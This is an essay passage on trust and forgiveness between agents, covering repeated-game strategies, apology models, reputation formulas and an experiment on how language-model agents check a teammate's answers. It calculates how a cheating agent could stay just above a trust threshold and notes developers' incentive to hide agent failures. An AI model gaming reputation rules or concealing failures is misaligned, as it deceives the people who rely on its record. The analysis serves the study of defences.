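The size of the threat matters most when a relationship may soon end. Under the condition Brembs gives, tit for tat can resist defectors only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, or an expected game of at least three rounds. Grim trigger needs a chance of only one half, or an expected two rounds. An intransigent trustor can therefore keep some partners cooperating when a forgiving one could not.

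If errors are rare and both players see each other's moves clearly, the threat also does little harm, because the players hardly ever carry it out. If players make one error in ten thousand moves on average, two grim-trigger players have a 99 percent chance of still cooperating after fifty rounds. The threat is therefore better suited to failures that rarely happen by accident. An honest agent will sometimes merge a faulty change, but it would almost never forge an audit record by accident, so a company could threaten a permanent ban for forgery with little risk of banning an honest agent.

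The weakness of this defence is that cooperation depends on the number of errors over the whole relationship, so a low error rate per move is not enough. If each player makes an error once in ten thousand moves, two grim-trigger players have only about a 14 percent chance of still cooperating after ten thousand rounds. A coding agent that merges six changes a day would reach ten thousand rounds in about four and a half years.

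Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, generalize the objection. They studied populations in which rules spread if they earn more than average, and asked which rules could repel an invasion of a given size by any mixture of other rules. They proved that no unforgiving rule can do this when players are patient and mistakes are rare, because patient players care about the distant future, by which time somebody will have made a mistake. Win-stay lose-shift can repel such invasions if mistakes are rare enough.

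Some models favour grim trigger. Brembs reports one by Nowak and Sigmund in which grim trigger and constant defection were the only evolutionarily stable rules among sixteen, although generous tit for tat, when added, could dominate a stable population instead. But stability is a poor reason to choose grim trigger. In a long game with errors, grim-trigger players spend nearly all their time defecting, and newcomers fail to displace them partly because they no longer cooperate with anyone.

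### Apologies that cost something

In all these games, a player sees what its partner did but not what the partner intended. An apology might reveal that intent if players who defected by accident were more willing to apologize. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) worked out when this happens.

In their model, a hundred players meet in random pairs for games of ten rounds on average. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. Before the first round, a player can pay 0.25 to propose an agreement that both will cooperate throughout. If the partner accepts, the agreement lasts until one of them defects. The defector then pays compensation of 4, and both players are free to behave as they like for the rest of the game. Players make mistakes at a fixed rate. They are more likely to imitate those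 who earn more.

When there were no apologies, the most successful players proposed an agreement, kept it, and defected for the rest of the game once it was broken. This strategy, which the researchers call revenge, is grim trigger with a fine added. It did better than either going back to tit for tat or refusing to play on. It also raised cooperation above the level the population reached without agreements, which supports an intransigent rule where no better remedy exists.

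Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then allowed a player that had defected to apologise by paying its partner a set amount. If the partner forgave, the agreement continued. When apologising cost more than cooperating, which cost 1, the best players kept agreements, apologised for their mistakes and forgave others who apologised. Cooperation rose above the level revenge had produced, and it rose most when mistakes were frequent.

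When an apology cost less than 1, the cost of cooperating for a round, cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had maintained without apologies. A player that defects and apologises at a cost of 0.5 saves 0.5 in every round, and its partner forgives it every time. Players who entered agreements intending to do this took over the population. The threshold is slightly higher, about 1.19, against cheats who let others pay for setting up the agreement.

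The required apology can also be too large. With a 10 percent error rate, an honest player makes about one mistake per ten-round game, and once the required apology exceeded about 7, revenge became the better choice again. When players could choose how large an apology to give and to demand, they never gained by demanding more than they were prepared to give.

These thresholds depend on what the offender saves and hardly at all on what the victim loses. A defection deprives the victim of 2, so an apology of 1.5 doesn't fully compensate the victim, but it is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Conversely, refunding a customer in full may not deter a company from cutting corners if it saves more than it refunds.

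The researchers call an apology sincere if it is expensive enough, but the model contains no remorse. The payment works because it makes deliberate cheating unprofitable. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) concludes more generally that apologies can support cooperation in such models only if they are costly, hard to fake or both. Words alone are neither costly nor hard to fake. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma and found that the models' apologies did not reliably predict cooperation.

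It is less obvious what would count as a penalty for a machine. In *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016) apply the model to software agents that deal with one another on behalf of their users. They argue that any measurable penalty would work if it counts against the agent's goals, and suggest a loss of standing with its user. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* adds that either the law or the agents' peers could set the penalty. A deposit that the developer forfeits after a failure might be simpler, since it would work even if the agent had no use for money.

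Lenaerts and colleagues also give a practical reason to build such a mechanism. Agents that took permanent revenge after every broken agreement would keep drawing their users into disputes, which the users had delegated the work to avoid.

### How people play when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people cope with the same problem by having 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a seven in eight chance of another, so games lasted about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned only of reversals to their own moves, so they couldn't tell whether a partner had defected by accident or on purpose.

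Cooperating gave the partner a benefit 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what it cost the cooperator. The researchers estimated which rules people were using, then calculated what each rule would earn per game against opponents using that mix of rules.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Moves that were cooperative | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | Tit for two tats |
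|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 15% | 3.73 | 3.02 | 1.79 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 49% | 18% | 8.53 | 8.40 | 9.02 | 8.69 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 33% | 11.33 | 12.33 | 14.67 | 14.65 |
| 4 | 59% | 32% | 21.04 | 23.99 | 29.23 | 29.67 |

Tit for two tats, a forgiving rule, retaliates only after two defections in a row. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the cooperator, tit for two tats earned the most of any rule people used. Grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection, earned about a fifth less. When cooperation was worth little, grim trigger earned more than every forgiving rule. Always defecting earned even more, so grim trigger probably did well because it gave up on cooperation early.

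Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish forgiveness from leniency, which means not retaliating against a first defection. A lenient version of grim trigger waits for three consecutive rounds in which someone has defected before it punishes, and then never forgives. It earned nearly as much as the best forgiving rules in the three treatments where cooperation could be profitable. Much of the harm from ordinary grim trigger comes from reacting to a single defection. With the 1 percent error rate used earlier, waiting for just two consecutive rounds with a defection would extend the average life of cooperation from about 50 rounds to nearly 2,600.

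That is encouraging for a trustor who wants to keep the option of a permanent ban, but a ban in an eight-round game lasts only a few rounds, so the experiment gives little evidence about the downside of one that lasts for years. A partner that knows the rule can also defect in every second round without triggering the ban, and tit for two tats has the same loophole. Hardly anyone in the experiment used this loophole, perhaps because exploiting lenient players would have earned very little more than cooperating with them.

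People became more patient when mistakes were possible. At the highest benefit, they let a first defection pass 42 percent of the time when there were no errors, 77 percent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 66 percent when it reversed one in eight. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Their patience seems to have been strategic, because the same people were no more generous when asked to share money with a stranger. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, the experiment's entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, which succeeded.

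Refusing to cooperate at all was the most costly behaviour. At the highest benefit, an estimated 23 percent of players always defected, and they earned about 30 percent less than they would have with tit for two tats. Many of them almost never cooperated, so they had little chance to learn that cooperating would earn them more.

### Partners that punishment cannot reach

A threat works only on a partner that can foresee the punishment and act differently because of it. A trading agent built to maximise profit may be such a partner, but the coding agent is not if it deleted the customer database because of a software fault. In that case, the prospect of a permanent ban would not have prevented the deletion, and charging for an apology would not prevent the next one. A strict rule can still protect the company by keeping the agent away from its data, but the company then has to justify the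 ban solely by the risk of another failure.

The mistakes in these games also differ from software faults. In the models, an error in one round does not make an error in the next more likely, so letting one pass is usually safe. A software fault tends to recur whenever the conditions that triggered it recur, so a single failure can be strong evidence of more to come. Forgiving one failure in three at random makes no sense with a faulty agent. It would be better to withhold trust until someone has repaired the fault, and then restore it fairly quickly.

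The models also do not distinguish between small and large failures. Lenaerts and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out both the severity of an offence and the intention behind it. A level of generosity that is safe in a game where every betrayal means a loss of 3 points is not necessarily safe with an agent whose failures range from a misplaced comma to a lost database.

Deterrence may still work on the developers who build an agent. A developer that could permanently lose a customer after one serious failure has a strong reason to test its agent thoroughly, but also a reason to hide the failure. A customer that relies on developers to report their own incidents may therefore learn more by promising to restore trust after an honest report and a working repair, and permanently banning only those that conceal failures.

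Even a partner that responds to incentives can escape punishment by leaving. Brembs describes models in which a defector leaves each victim as soon as the victim stops cooperating, then looks for another. If defectors can find new victims quickly, cooperation cannot survive, however severely each victim would have punished a second offence. Software agents can change partners in a fraction of a second, so a cheat will lose little when one trustor refuses to deal with it, unless other trustors hear about the offence.

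## Reputation systems that forget, regret and forgive

A trustor that has never met a cheat can still avoid it if earlier victims report what happened. Reputation systems collect such reports and turn them into a score that every trustor can see. Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to use them, because their customers are often strangers who trade only once. A shared score punishes a cheat more widely than any single victim could, but it can also drive many partners away from an honest agent after one mistake. The designer therefore has to decide how much a failure lowers the score and for how long.

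### From private trust to a shared score

The earliest computer models of trust were private. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, gave artificial agents a formula for deciding whether to cooperate with one another, and tried it out on a population of simple agents. Marsh (2021), in *Trust Systems*, presents a later version. Each agent has a general trust in its partner, on a scale that starts at −1 and stops just short of 1, because Marsh regards complete trust as blind faith. For a particular task, the agent then works out two quantities:

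**situational trust = utility × importance × general trust**

**trust threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance**

An agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a threshold. The importance of the task multiplies both the trust and the threshold, so it normally cancels out of the decision. Afterwards, trust rises or falls further if the task was important.

An agent estimates general trust from the dealings it remembers, and how it does so largely determines how forgiving it is. A realist takes the average of those dealings, an optimist the best and a pessimist the worst. A pessimist that remembers twenty dealings will count one failure fully against a partner for the next twenty, then not at all. If it remembers every dealing, it will never forgive a failure. An optimist overlooks any number of failures as long as it remembers one success.

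Marsh also suggests making trust slow to gain and quick to lose, by subtracting ten times the task's importance after a failure and adding a tenth of it after a success. The loss is a hundred times the gain, not ten times as Marsh says. For a task of importance 0.1, a failure lowers trust by 1 point and a success raises it by 0.01, so it takes a hundred successes to make up for one failure. The evidence that people behave like this is mixed. Marsh cites an experiment by Jonker and colleagues in which people reached full trust after two good experiences and full distrust after two or three bad ones.

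Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, replaced such hand-made formulas with one from statistics. If an agent has r good outcomes and s bad ones, then

**score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)**

This score is the agent's expected success rate, assuming every possible rate was equally likely before any evidence arrived. A newcomer scores 0.5, and an agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.8. The formula resembles the trading agents' moral image, but it adds one good and one bad outcome in advance so that a single success cannot produce a perfect score. A half-satisfied customer can add 0.5 to each count, and the system adds up reports from many customers.

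The basic model assumes that an agent's chance of success never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. This is false of an agent that has reformed or started to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the counts of past successes and failures by a forgetting factor whenever a new outcome arrives.

### How long a failure counts

With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a long run of successes brings the weighted success count r up to a limit of 10, since 10 × 0.9 + 1 = 10. The score is then 11/12. A failure changes the counts to 9 good and 1 bad, and ten more successes reduce the failure's weight to 0.35.

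| | Before the failure | Just after it | After ten more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting factor of 0.9, long clean record | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.888 |
| No forgetting, 50 successes | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.968 |

In the system that remembers everything, the failure lowers the agent's score by less than 0.02, compared with more than 0.08 in the system that forgets. But the agent then needs 51 more successes to return to 0.981, and it will always score slightly below an agent with as many successes and no failure.

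So a long memory doesn't make a rule intransigent. With a trust threshold of 0.8, neither agent in the table would lose any work. To keep the agent with 50 successes below 0.8 for another thousand successes, a system without forgetting would have to count its one failure as 262 failures. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, even after that penalty the agent would be back to 0.8 after 48 successes, and a penalty ten times heavier would add only about 22 more. A designer who wants a permanent bar has to combine full memory with enormous weights on failures, or write the ban as a separate rule.

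Forgetting limits how high a score can go, even for agents that never fail. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, no agent can score above 0.917, so a threshold of 0.95 would exclude everyone. If the system keeps only the latest outcome, the highest possible score is two thirds.

In return, forgetting exposes a change for the worse much sooner. If the system forgets nothing, an agent with 50 successes drops below 0.8 only after twelve failures in a row. With a factor of 0.9, two are enough. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, describe the choice of factor as a trade-off between accuracy and the amount of evidence, and propose a way to avoid setting the factor by hand. Their method treats an agent's past record like advice from a third party. If the record predicts the latest outcomes badly, the trustor gives it less weight. In simulations,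 this produced accurate estimates for agents that changed their behaviour often. However, Wang and colleagues assume that agents do not respond to rewards or sanctions, so their results provide little evidence of how the method would handle a cheat that studies the rule.

### Regret and the waiting period

In 2009, Marsh and Pamela Briggs extended Marsh's private model so that an agent could regret having trusted a partner and later forgive it. Marsh sets out the formulas in *Trust Systems*. The victim first calculates its regret:

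**regret = (utility expected − utility received) × personal cost**

The personal cost represents what the victim lost, what it meant to the victim and how it felt. These are hard to measure in a machine, so Marsh suggests substitutes. With a familiar partner, the personal cost is the trust threshold plus the importance of the relationship. With a stranger, it is the importance of the task. The victim then reduces its general trust:

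**loss of trust = (trust threshold + situational trust) ÷ understanding × (victim's regret − offender's regret)**

"Understanding" is a number the designer chooses, and a higher one makes the victim more lenient.

Suppose a company has a general trust of 0.8 in its coding agent. For a typical merge, it sets utility at 0.9, importance at 0.8, risk at 0.4 and competence at 0.8. The agent may merge because situational trust is 0.576, above the threshold of 0.4. It could still do so if general trust fell to about 0.56. A bad merge then yields a utility of 0.2 instead of 0.9. If the relationship has an importance of 0.6, the personal cost is 1 and the company's regret is 0.7. Suppose also that the developer's regret on the agent's behalf is 0.3 and the company's understanding is 1. General trust then falls by 0.976 × 0.4, or about 0.39, to 0.41, which is too low for the agent to merge.

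Forgiveness comes after a wait, and raises trust by a set amount:

**recovery = (offender's regret − victim's regret + importance of the relationship) ÷ unforgivingness × trust before the failure**

Unforgivingness is another number the designer chooses, and it also sets the length of the wait, in whatever unit of time suits the agents. If unforgivingness is 0.8, the recovery is 0.2, general trust returns to 0.61 and the agent may merge again. If the developer had shown no regret, trust would have dropped to 0.12 and the recovery would have been −0.1, so waiting would not have helped.

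Some victims do not forgive. Others refuse because their trust has fallen below Marsh's limit of forgivability, −(1 − unforgivingness), which is −0.2 for this company. If the bad merge had destroyed enough data to give a utility of −1, general trust would have fallen to −0.76 and stayed there. The model can therefore permanently bar an agent, as grim trigger does, but not for a small failure.

Under this rule, a distrusted agent can regain trust even if nobody gives it work. But time alone is poor evidence that anything has changed, so the company would do better to start the waiting period when the developer repairs the fault. Marsh also says that a worse betrayal should mean a longer wait, but in the formula the wait depends only on the victim's unforgivingness, while severity affects how much trust returns.

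The offender's regret is easier to abuse. If the developer claims as much regret as the company feels, the company loses no trust, and if the developer claims more, the company's trust would rise after a failure. Marsh acknowledges that expressions of regret may be insincere. Since apologies that required little sacrifice invited cheating in the repeated games, a designer should probably count regret only when the offender gives something up, such as by paying compensation.

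### Software that advises the victim

In *Reinventing Forgiveness*, Asimina Vasalou and Jeremy Pitt (2005) use software differently, to help a person decide whether to forgive. They argue that ordinary ratings leave out the apologies and repairs that help people recover from an offence offline. They cite research suggesting that people punished for an unintended offence often become angry and less cooperative, whereas those who are forgiven often try to make amends. An honest seller who accidentally sent the wrong product might therefore leave a site that permanently marked their record.

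Vasalou and Pitt designed their system for an online learning community. Each member has a "moral agent", which first judges an offence by its severity, whether it seems intentional, and how often the offender has done similar things. The agent then considers any apology or repair, the benefits and costs of the relationship, and grounds for empathy, such as visible embarrassment or a similar offence in the victim's own past. The judgment of the offence carries the most weight, so an apology that is enough for a minor offence may not be enough for a serious one. Vasalou and Pitt did not set the exact percentages, but planned to survey members about which acts they considered violations and how forgivable those acts were.

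In one example, Nick hands in poor work for a project he shares with Lidia. Her agent reminds her that she has benefited from working with him, that this is his first offence, and that she did something similar a few months earlier, but it leaves the decision to her. Lidia gives him another chance, though forgiving him doesn't rule out a penalty.

*In praise of forgiveness* (Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt, 2008) later tested how victims responded to offenders who had acted unintentionally or only occasionally. It compared a plain reputation system, a system that could also show the victim an apology, and a system that added a "forgiveness" component that presented information showing the offender was trustworthy. An apology restored trust only if the offender cooperated in a later interaction. The forgiveness component restored trust immediately, and the effect lasted into the next interaction.

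It makes sense that the component worked faster, since a good record gives the victim more reason to expect better conduct than an apology alone. But the offenders in the experiment deserved a second chance. Such a system might also persuade a victim to deal again with a fraudster who had carefully built up a good record. Vasalou and Pitt had warned that users might manipulate a forgiveness system, and that it might spare offenders deserved punishment.

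Some of this work does not transfer to artificial offenders. Vasalou found in *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas* that a mechanism that made offenders more self-conscious also led them to reverse their offensive behaviour. Such a mechanism would not work on software that feels no shame.

### Earning trust cheaply and spending it

Jøsang and Ismail observe that reputation is an asset its owner can cash in. Marsh describes a seller who joins eBay as "john1234", sells many small things honestly, slowly raises the prices, and finally takes a large payment and disappears. Jøsang and Ismail report a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

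A more patient agent cheats only occasionally. With a threshold of 0.8 and a forgetting factor of 0.9, an established agent can cheat in every twelfth deal indefinitely without losing its partners' trust. Without forgetting, it can eventually cheat in nearly one deal in five, because its score approaches its overall success rate.

One defence is to give failures more weight. The table below shows the effect of counting each failure as five, again with a threshold of 0.8 and a forgetting factor of 0.9. It assumes that agents below the threshold can still work under review.

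| | Failures count once | Failures count five times |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer that never fails | Trusted after 4 successes | Trusted after 4 successes |
| Newcomer whose first job fails | Trusted after 7 further successes | Trusted after 14 further successes |
| Established honest agent that fails once | Stays trusted, at 0.833 | Drops to 0.625 and needs 11 successes |
| Established agent that cheats whenever it is trusted | Cheats in one job in 6, with the other 5 under review | Cheats in one job in 14, with the other 13 under review |

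With the heavier weight, the cheat strikes less than half as often and does thirteen supervised jobs, instead of five, for each one it exploits. The patient cheat that struck in every twelfth deal can no longer stay trusted either, because a single failure now takes any agent below the threshold. The heavier weight also hurts honest agents that make mistakes. The established agent loses nothing under the milder rule but does eleven jobs under review with the stricter one.

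The john1234 fraud needs a different defence, because the seller has no recorded failures until buyers have been defrauded. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each report by the value of the transaction. If every thousand dollars of sales counts as one outcome and nothing is forgotten, fifty honest ten-dollar sales give a score of 0.6, compared with 0.981 under equal weights. The fraudster would have to do a substantial amount of honest business before anyone trusted them with a large sale.

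An honest newcomer would also need 300 ten-dollar sales, instead of three, to reach the threshold of 0.8. For honest sellers who make mistakes, the effect depends on the value of the failed sale. Losing a ten-dollar parcel barely changes the score, but a newcomer whose first sale, for $20,000, fails would need $83,000 of successful sales to reach the threshold. Marsh's private model is gentler. Because risk raises its threshold, a trustor can accept a newcomer for small deals and refuse them for large ones without marking down their record.

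Neither defence stops fraudsters from praising each other. Jøsang and Ismail address this by discounting each report according to the reputation of whoever made it, so a report from someone with no record counts for nothing. Creating fake customers is then useless, but the two men with the painting also had honest sales behind them, so their praise would still count. The discount also excludes reports from honest newcomers, so if a cheat chooses only victims who have just joined, their complaints will not lower its score.

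### Leaving a bad record behind

An agent that commits fraud as "john1234" can return seconds later as "tim1234". Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick called this the problem of cheap pseudonyms, and it undermines any penalty that leaves an agent worse off than a newcomer. If failures count five times as much as successes, an established agent that fails needs eleven successes to regain trust, while a newcomer needs four to earn it, so the agent gets back to work sooner under a new name, even if its failure was an honest mistake.

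Marsh regards forgiveness as part of the answer. An agent that expects forgiveness has less reason to hide, and its partners keep a record they can learn from. The arithmetic supports this for honest agents. When failures count once, an established agent still scores 0.833 after its mistake, compared with 0.5 for a newcomer, so it would be foolish to start again as a newcomer. But forgiveness will not keep a fraudster who always meant to take the money and leave, and Marsh accepts that it suits mistakes better than deliberate betrayals.

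The other remedy is to make new identities expensive, for example by charging an entry fee. In the example, a new name saves the agent seven jobs under review, so the fee should be at least what those jobs would cost it. Honest newcomers would have to pay the fee too, though they have done nothing wrong. A deposit returned after a period of good conduct would reduce the burden, but it would still exclude newcomers who could not raise the money.

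Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming that the system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity. With software, a developer can release the same program under another name, so the system would have to authenticate the developer too. A score attached to the developer is harder to discard, but it penalizes a sound agent for the failures of the developer's other agents. When identities are fixed or hard to change, the case for a forgiving update rule is stronger, because an honest agent that has erred has no other way to recover.

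### Emergent Trust Learning

Some recent work does without identities altogether. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, published a rule in March 2026 called Emergent Trust Learning, which they add to agents that learn from their own rewards. Each agent keeps a trust value between −1 and 1 and changes it after every step:

**change in trust = α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-term trust − current trust)**

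Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was, and dissatisfaction measures harm, risk or unfairness. Because they have separate weights, a designer can make trust fall faster than it rises. If β is five times α, a bad outcome cancels five equally good ones. The last term pulls trust towards its long-term average, so an agent with a good history begins to recover from a bad outcome before its next good one. After a long bad period, the same term holds trust down. Chen and colleagues do not report the values of α, β and γ they used, so readers cannot tell how forgiving their agents were.

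An agent can trust its surroundings instead of a particular partner. A cheat then gains nothing by changing its name, since nobody keeps records on individual agents. But a reliable agent cannot earn a better reputation than its neighbours, and it shares the blame for whatever they do.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule in three simulated settings. In the simplest, agents gathered resources on a grid where harvested squares took time to recover. Over 30 runs, agents with the trust rule got into fewer conflicts and left more resources behind than the same learners without it.

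The next setting was a tower with one agent on each of four floors. A platform carried four units of food down from the top, and each agent could take up to two, so two greedy agents at the top would leave nothing for the others. The agents moved to random floors after every round. With the trust rule, their success rate stayed above 90 percent, while two standard learning methods never achieved stable cooperation. The researchers then forced all the agents to be greedy for 200 episodes. The success rate fell almost to zero and took about 3,000 episodes to climb back above 90 percent.

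This shows that the rule allows recovery, but recovery takes about fifteen times as long as the period of greed. The task also differs from forgiving an offender, because all the agents had been greedy, none by choice, and they had to learn how to share as well as whether to trust.

The third test was a prisoner's dilemma tournament with games of 500 rounds and the same payoffs as the earlier examples. The opponents included tit for tat, constant cooperation, constant defection and random play. Two more switched after an opening phase, one from cooperation to defection and the other the reverse. A strategy succeeded in a game if it averaged more than 2.5 points a round, and the trust rule had the highest success rate overall. It lost some rounds to defectors before it stopped cooperating with them, and it built stable cooperation with partners that reciprocated.

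The opponent that switched to defection resembles john1234, and the rule limited the damage because the game lasted long enough for trust to fall. But a fraudster on eBay needs only one large sale. None of the opponents defected just rarely enough to stay trusted. Every game also began with new agents, so none could carry a bad record into the next game or escape one.

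## Language-model agents that check a teammate's work

The designer of a reputation system chooses its forgetting factor and penalties, but nobody sets such numbers for a language-model agent. How readily the agent forgives depends on its training, its instructions and what it remembers, so researchers have to infer from its behavior how it updates its trust.

One way to measure trust between agents is to give them a small budget for checking one another's work and count how much of it they use, as Chen (2026) did in *Trust Between AI Agents*. An agent that leaves a teammate's answer unchecked is relying on that answer to be right.

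### A game in which checking costs a coin

Four agents, A to D, try to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

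A, B and C run on the model under test, and D is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. The other three can only infer that D was wrong from a conflicting answer to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models check a lot even without reason for suspicion, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally during a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. Chen measured trust as how much less the model checked when it had memory.

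The memoryless versions played at least 50 games each. The versions with memory played five series of games with a D that was always right, and ten series of eleven games on each of five failure schedules. On these schedules, D failed in game 1 only, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5.

### What a good record earned and what one failure cost

The table gives the average number of checks per game by A, B and C together. Chen counted only games in which D was right, so the last column covers the ten games after D's failure.

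| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent when D was always right. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

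The effect of a single early failure varied widely between models. Opus still reduced its checking nearly 80 percent as much as it did for a perfect partner, and GPT-5.1 nearly 70 percent as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reduce its checking at all. Sonnet checked no more than if D had never failed, although Chen says that checking after the failure was well above that level.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models cut back their checks on a partner with a clean record within a few games, but by game 11 most had still not cut them back as far for a partner that failed at the start. Some of the reputation formulas described earlier have the same asymmetry built in.

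The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After one early failure by D, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at D, compared with 7 percent without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28 percent, up from 3. Opus made about 0.8 more checks per game than with a perfect partner, but roughly half of the extra checks went to teammates that had never been wrong. Chen compares this to collective punishment, since one unreliable member leads to more checking across the whole team.

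### Two failures together and two apart

Chen published full results for every schedule only for the two Claude models. The figures for D below are approximate because each is the average number of checks multiplied by the average share aimed at D.

| Games in which D failed | Opus: all checks | Opus: checks on D | Sonnet: all checks | Sonnet: checks on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no memory) | 4.86 | 1.2 | 5.30 | 1.3 |
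| None | 1.33 | 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 0.5 | 2.19 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 0.8 | 2.11 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 0.7 | 2.87 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 1.2 | 2.13 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 1.5 | 2.15 | 1.0 |

Total checking was almost the same whether D failed in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5, but the timing of the failures changed whom the models checked. After two failures in a row, both models checked D about as often as they would have checked a stranger, while still checking A, B and C less. When the two failures were far apart, Sonnet treated D like a partner that had never failed.

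A score with a forgetting factor would do the reverse. With a factor of 0.9 and the reputation formula used earlier, D's score after game 11 would be 0.80 if it had failed in games 1 and 2, and 0.79 if it had failed in games 1 and 5, because the failure in game 5 would have faded less. Chen suggests that the models remember a narrative rather than a count of failures. Each agent carries a running summary from game to game, and two failures in a row are easier to summarise as "D is unreliable".

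Part of the difference comes from the timing of the measurements. When D failed in games 1 and 5, three of the nine measured games came before the second failure, which lowers the average. But the share of checks aimed at D also shrank in the later games of that schedule, so timing probably does not explain the whole difference.

Whether the models were right to react this way depends on what caused the failures. A run of failures may come from one fault, such as a bad software update, and matters little once someone has fixed that fault. Scattered failures can mean that a partner has a steady error rate nobody has addressed. If agents keep avoiding a repaired component, their operator could correct the agents' summaries, which would probably work faster than waiting for a long run of good results.

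### Too much checking

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and did the worst. In the games with a failing partner, 99 percent of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered and 1 percent from wrong passwords. For GPT-5.1, which checked the least, the figures were 68 and 32 percent. Given the models' survival rates, Flash lost about 56 of every hundred agents because nobody volunteered and fewer than one to a wrong password, while GPT-5.1 lost about 11 and 5. If checking explains the difference, then for every hundred agents it prevented four or five deaths from wrong passwords but caused about 45 more in rounds without a volunteer.

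Constant checking may not explain all of Flash's poor results. Flash averaged 0.86 coins when its teammate D was always right and 1.17 when D failed once, so it played badly in both cases, and the constant checking may be a symptom of that. Opus and Sonnet checked about 45 percent more than GPT-5.1 and survived almost as often, so moderate extra checking reduced their coins but barely affected their survival.

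The ranking also changed as D became less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins with a perfect partner, just behind GPT-5.1, but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet's score fell from 3.08 to 2.71. A company that expects such failures might therefore prefer Sonnet to Gemini, even though Sonnet scores lower with a perfect partner.

Chen concludes that forcing agents to check everything is not a safety policy. This is a sound warning where delay is dangerous, but the game's penalty for delay is unusually harsh. A life is lost in every round without a volunteer, whereas a wrong password kills only the agent that gave it. For a coding agent, waiting for a review takes a few hours, while a bad merge can destroy someone else's records, so much more checking could be worthwhile.

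### Trust or a habit of saving effort

Most of the models responded to D's record, which Chen takes as evidence that they had not simply learned that checks are expensive. A model concerned only with saving coins, Chen argues, would save them whatever the record. The agents' own reasoning also supports this. One Opus agent justified skipping its checks by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in the previous games.

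This reply is convincing for GPT-5.1, which checked D about nine times as often after one failure as when D was always right. It is weaker for Sonnet, which appears to have checked D just as often after one failure as when D was always right. Sonnet clearly responded to D's record only when the failures came close together.

The baseline also leaves some doubt about why agents check less, because a memoryless agent forgets not only D's record but everything else about earlier games, including how often the first password worked. When every teammate has always been right, less checking could reflect trust in D, trust in the others, or confidence that the game usually goes well. Replacing D with a newcomer after several good games would help to distinguish these explanations. Checking would rise again if the agents had trusted D in particular, and stay low if they had fallen into a habit.

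Even a clear result would show only whether an agent chooses to rely on a teammate, not whether it believes the teammate is reliable. An agent may think a teammate is unreliable and still decide that checking its work isn't worth it.

The game is also much simpler than most work. Its puzzles use one- and two-digit numbers, so a check almost always shows whether an answer is right, whereas a software review takes time and can miss the fault. All three developers have since released stronger models. Although only the more capable models in the experiment formed strong trust, these newer ones may not, since research on more realistic tasks suggests that capability is a poor guide to how carefully a team checks its work.

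### Teams that check too little

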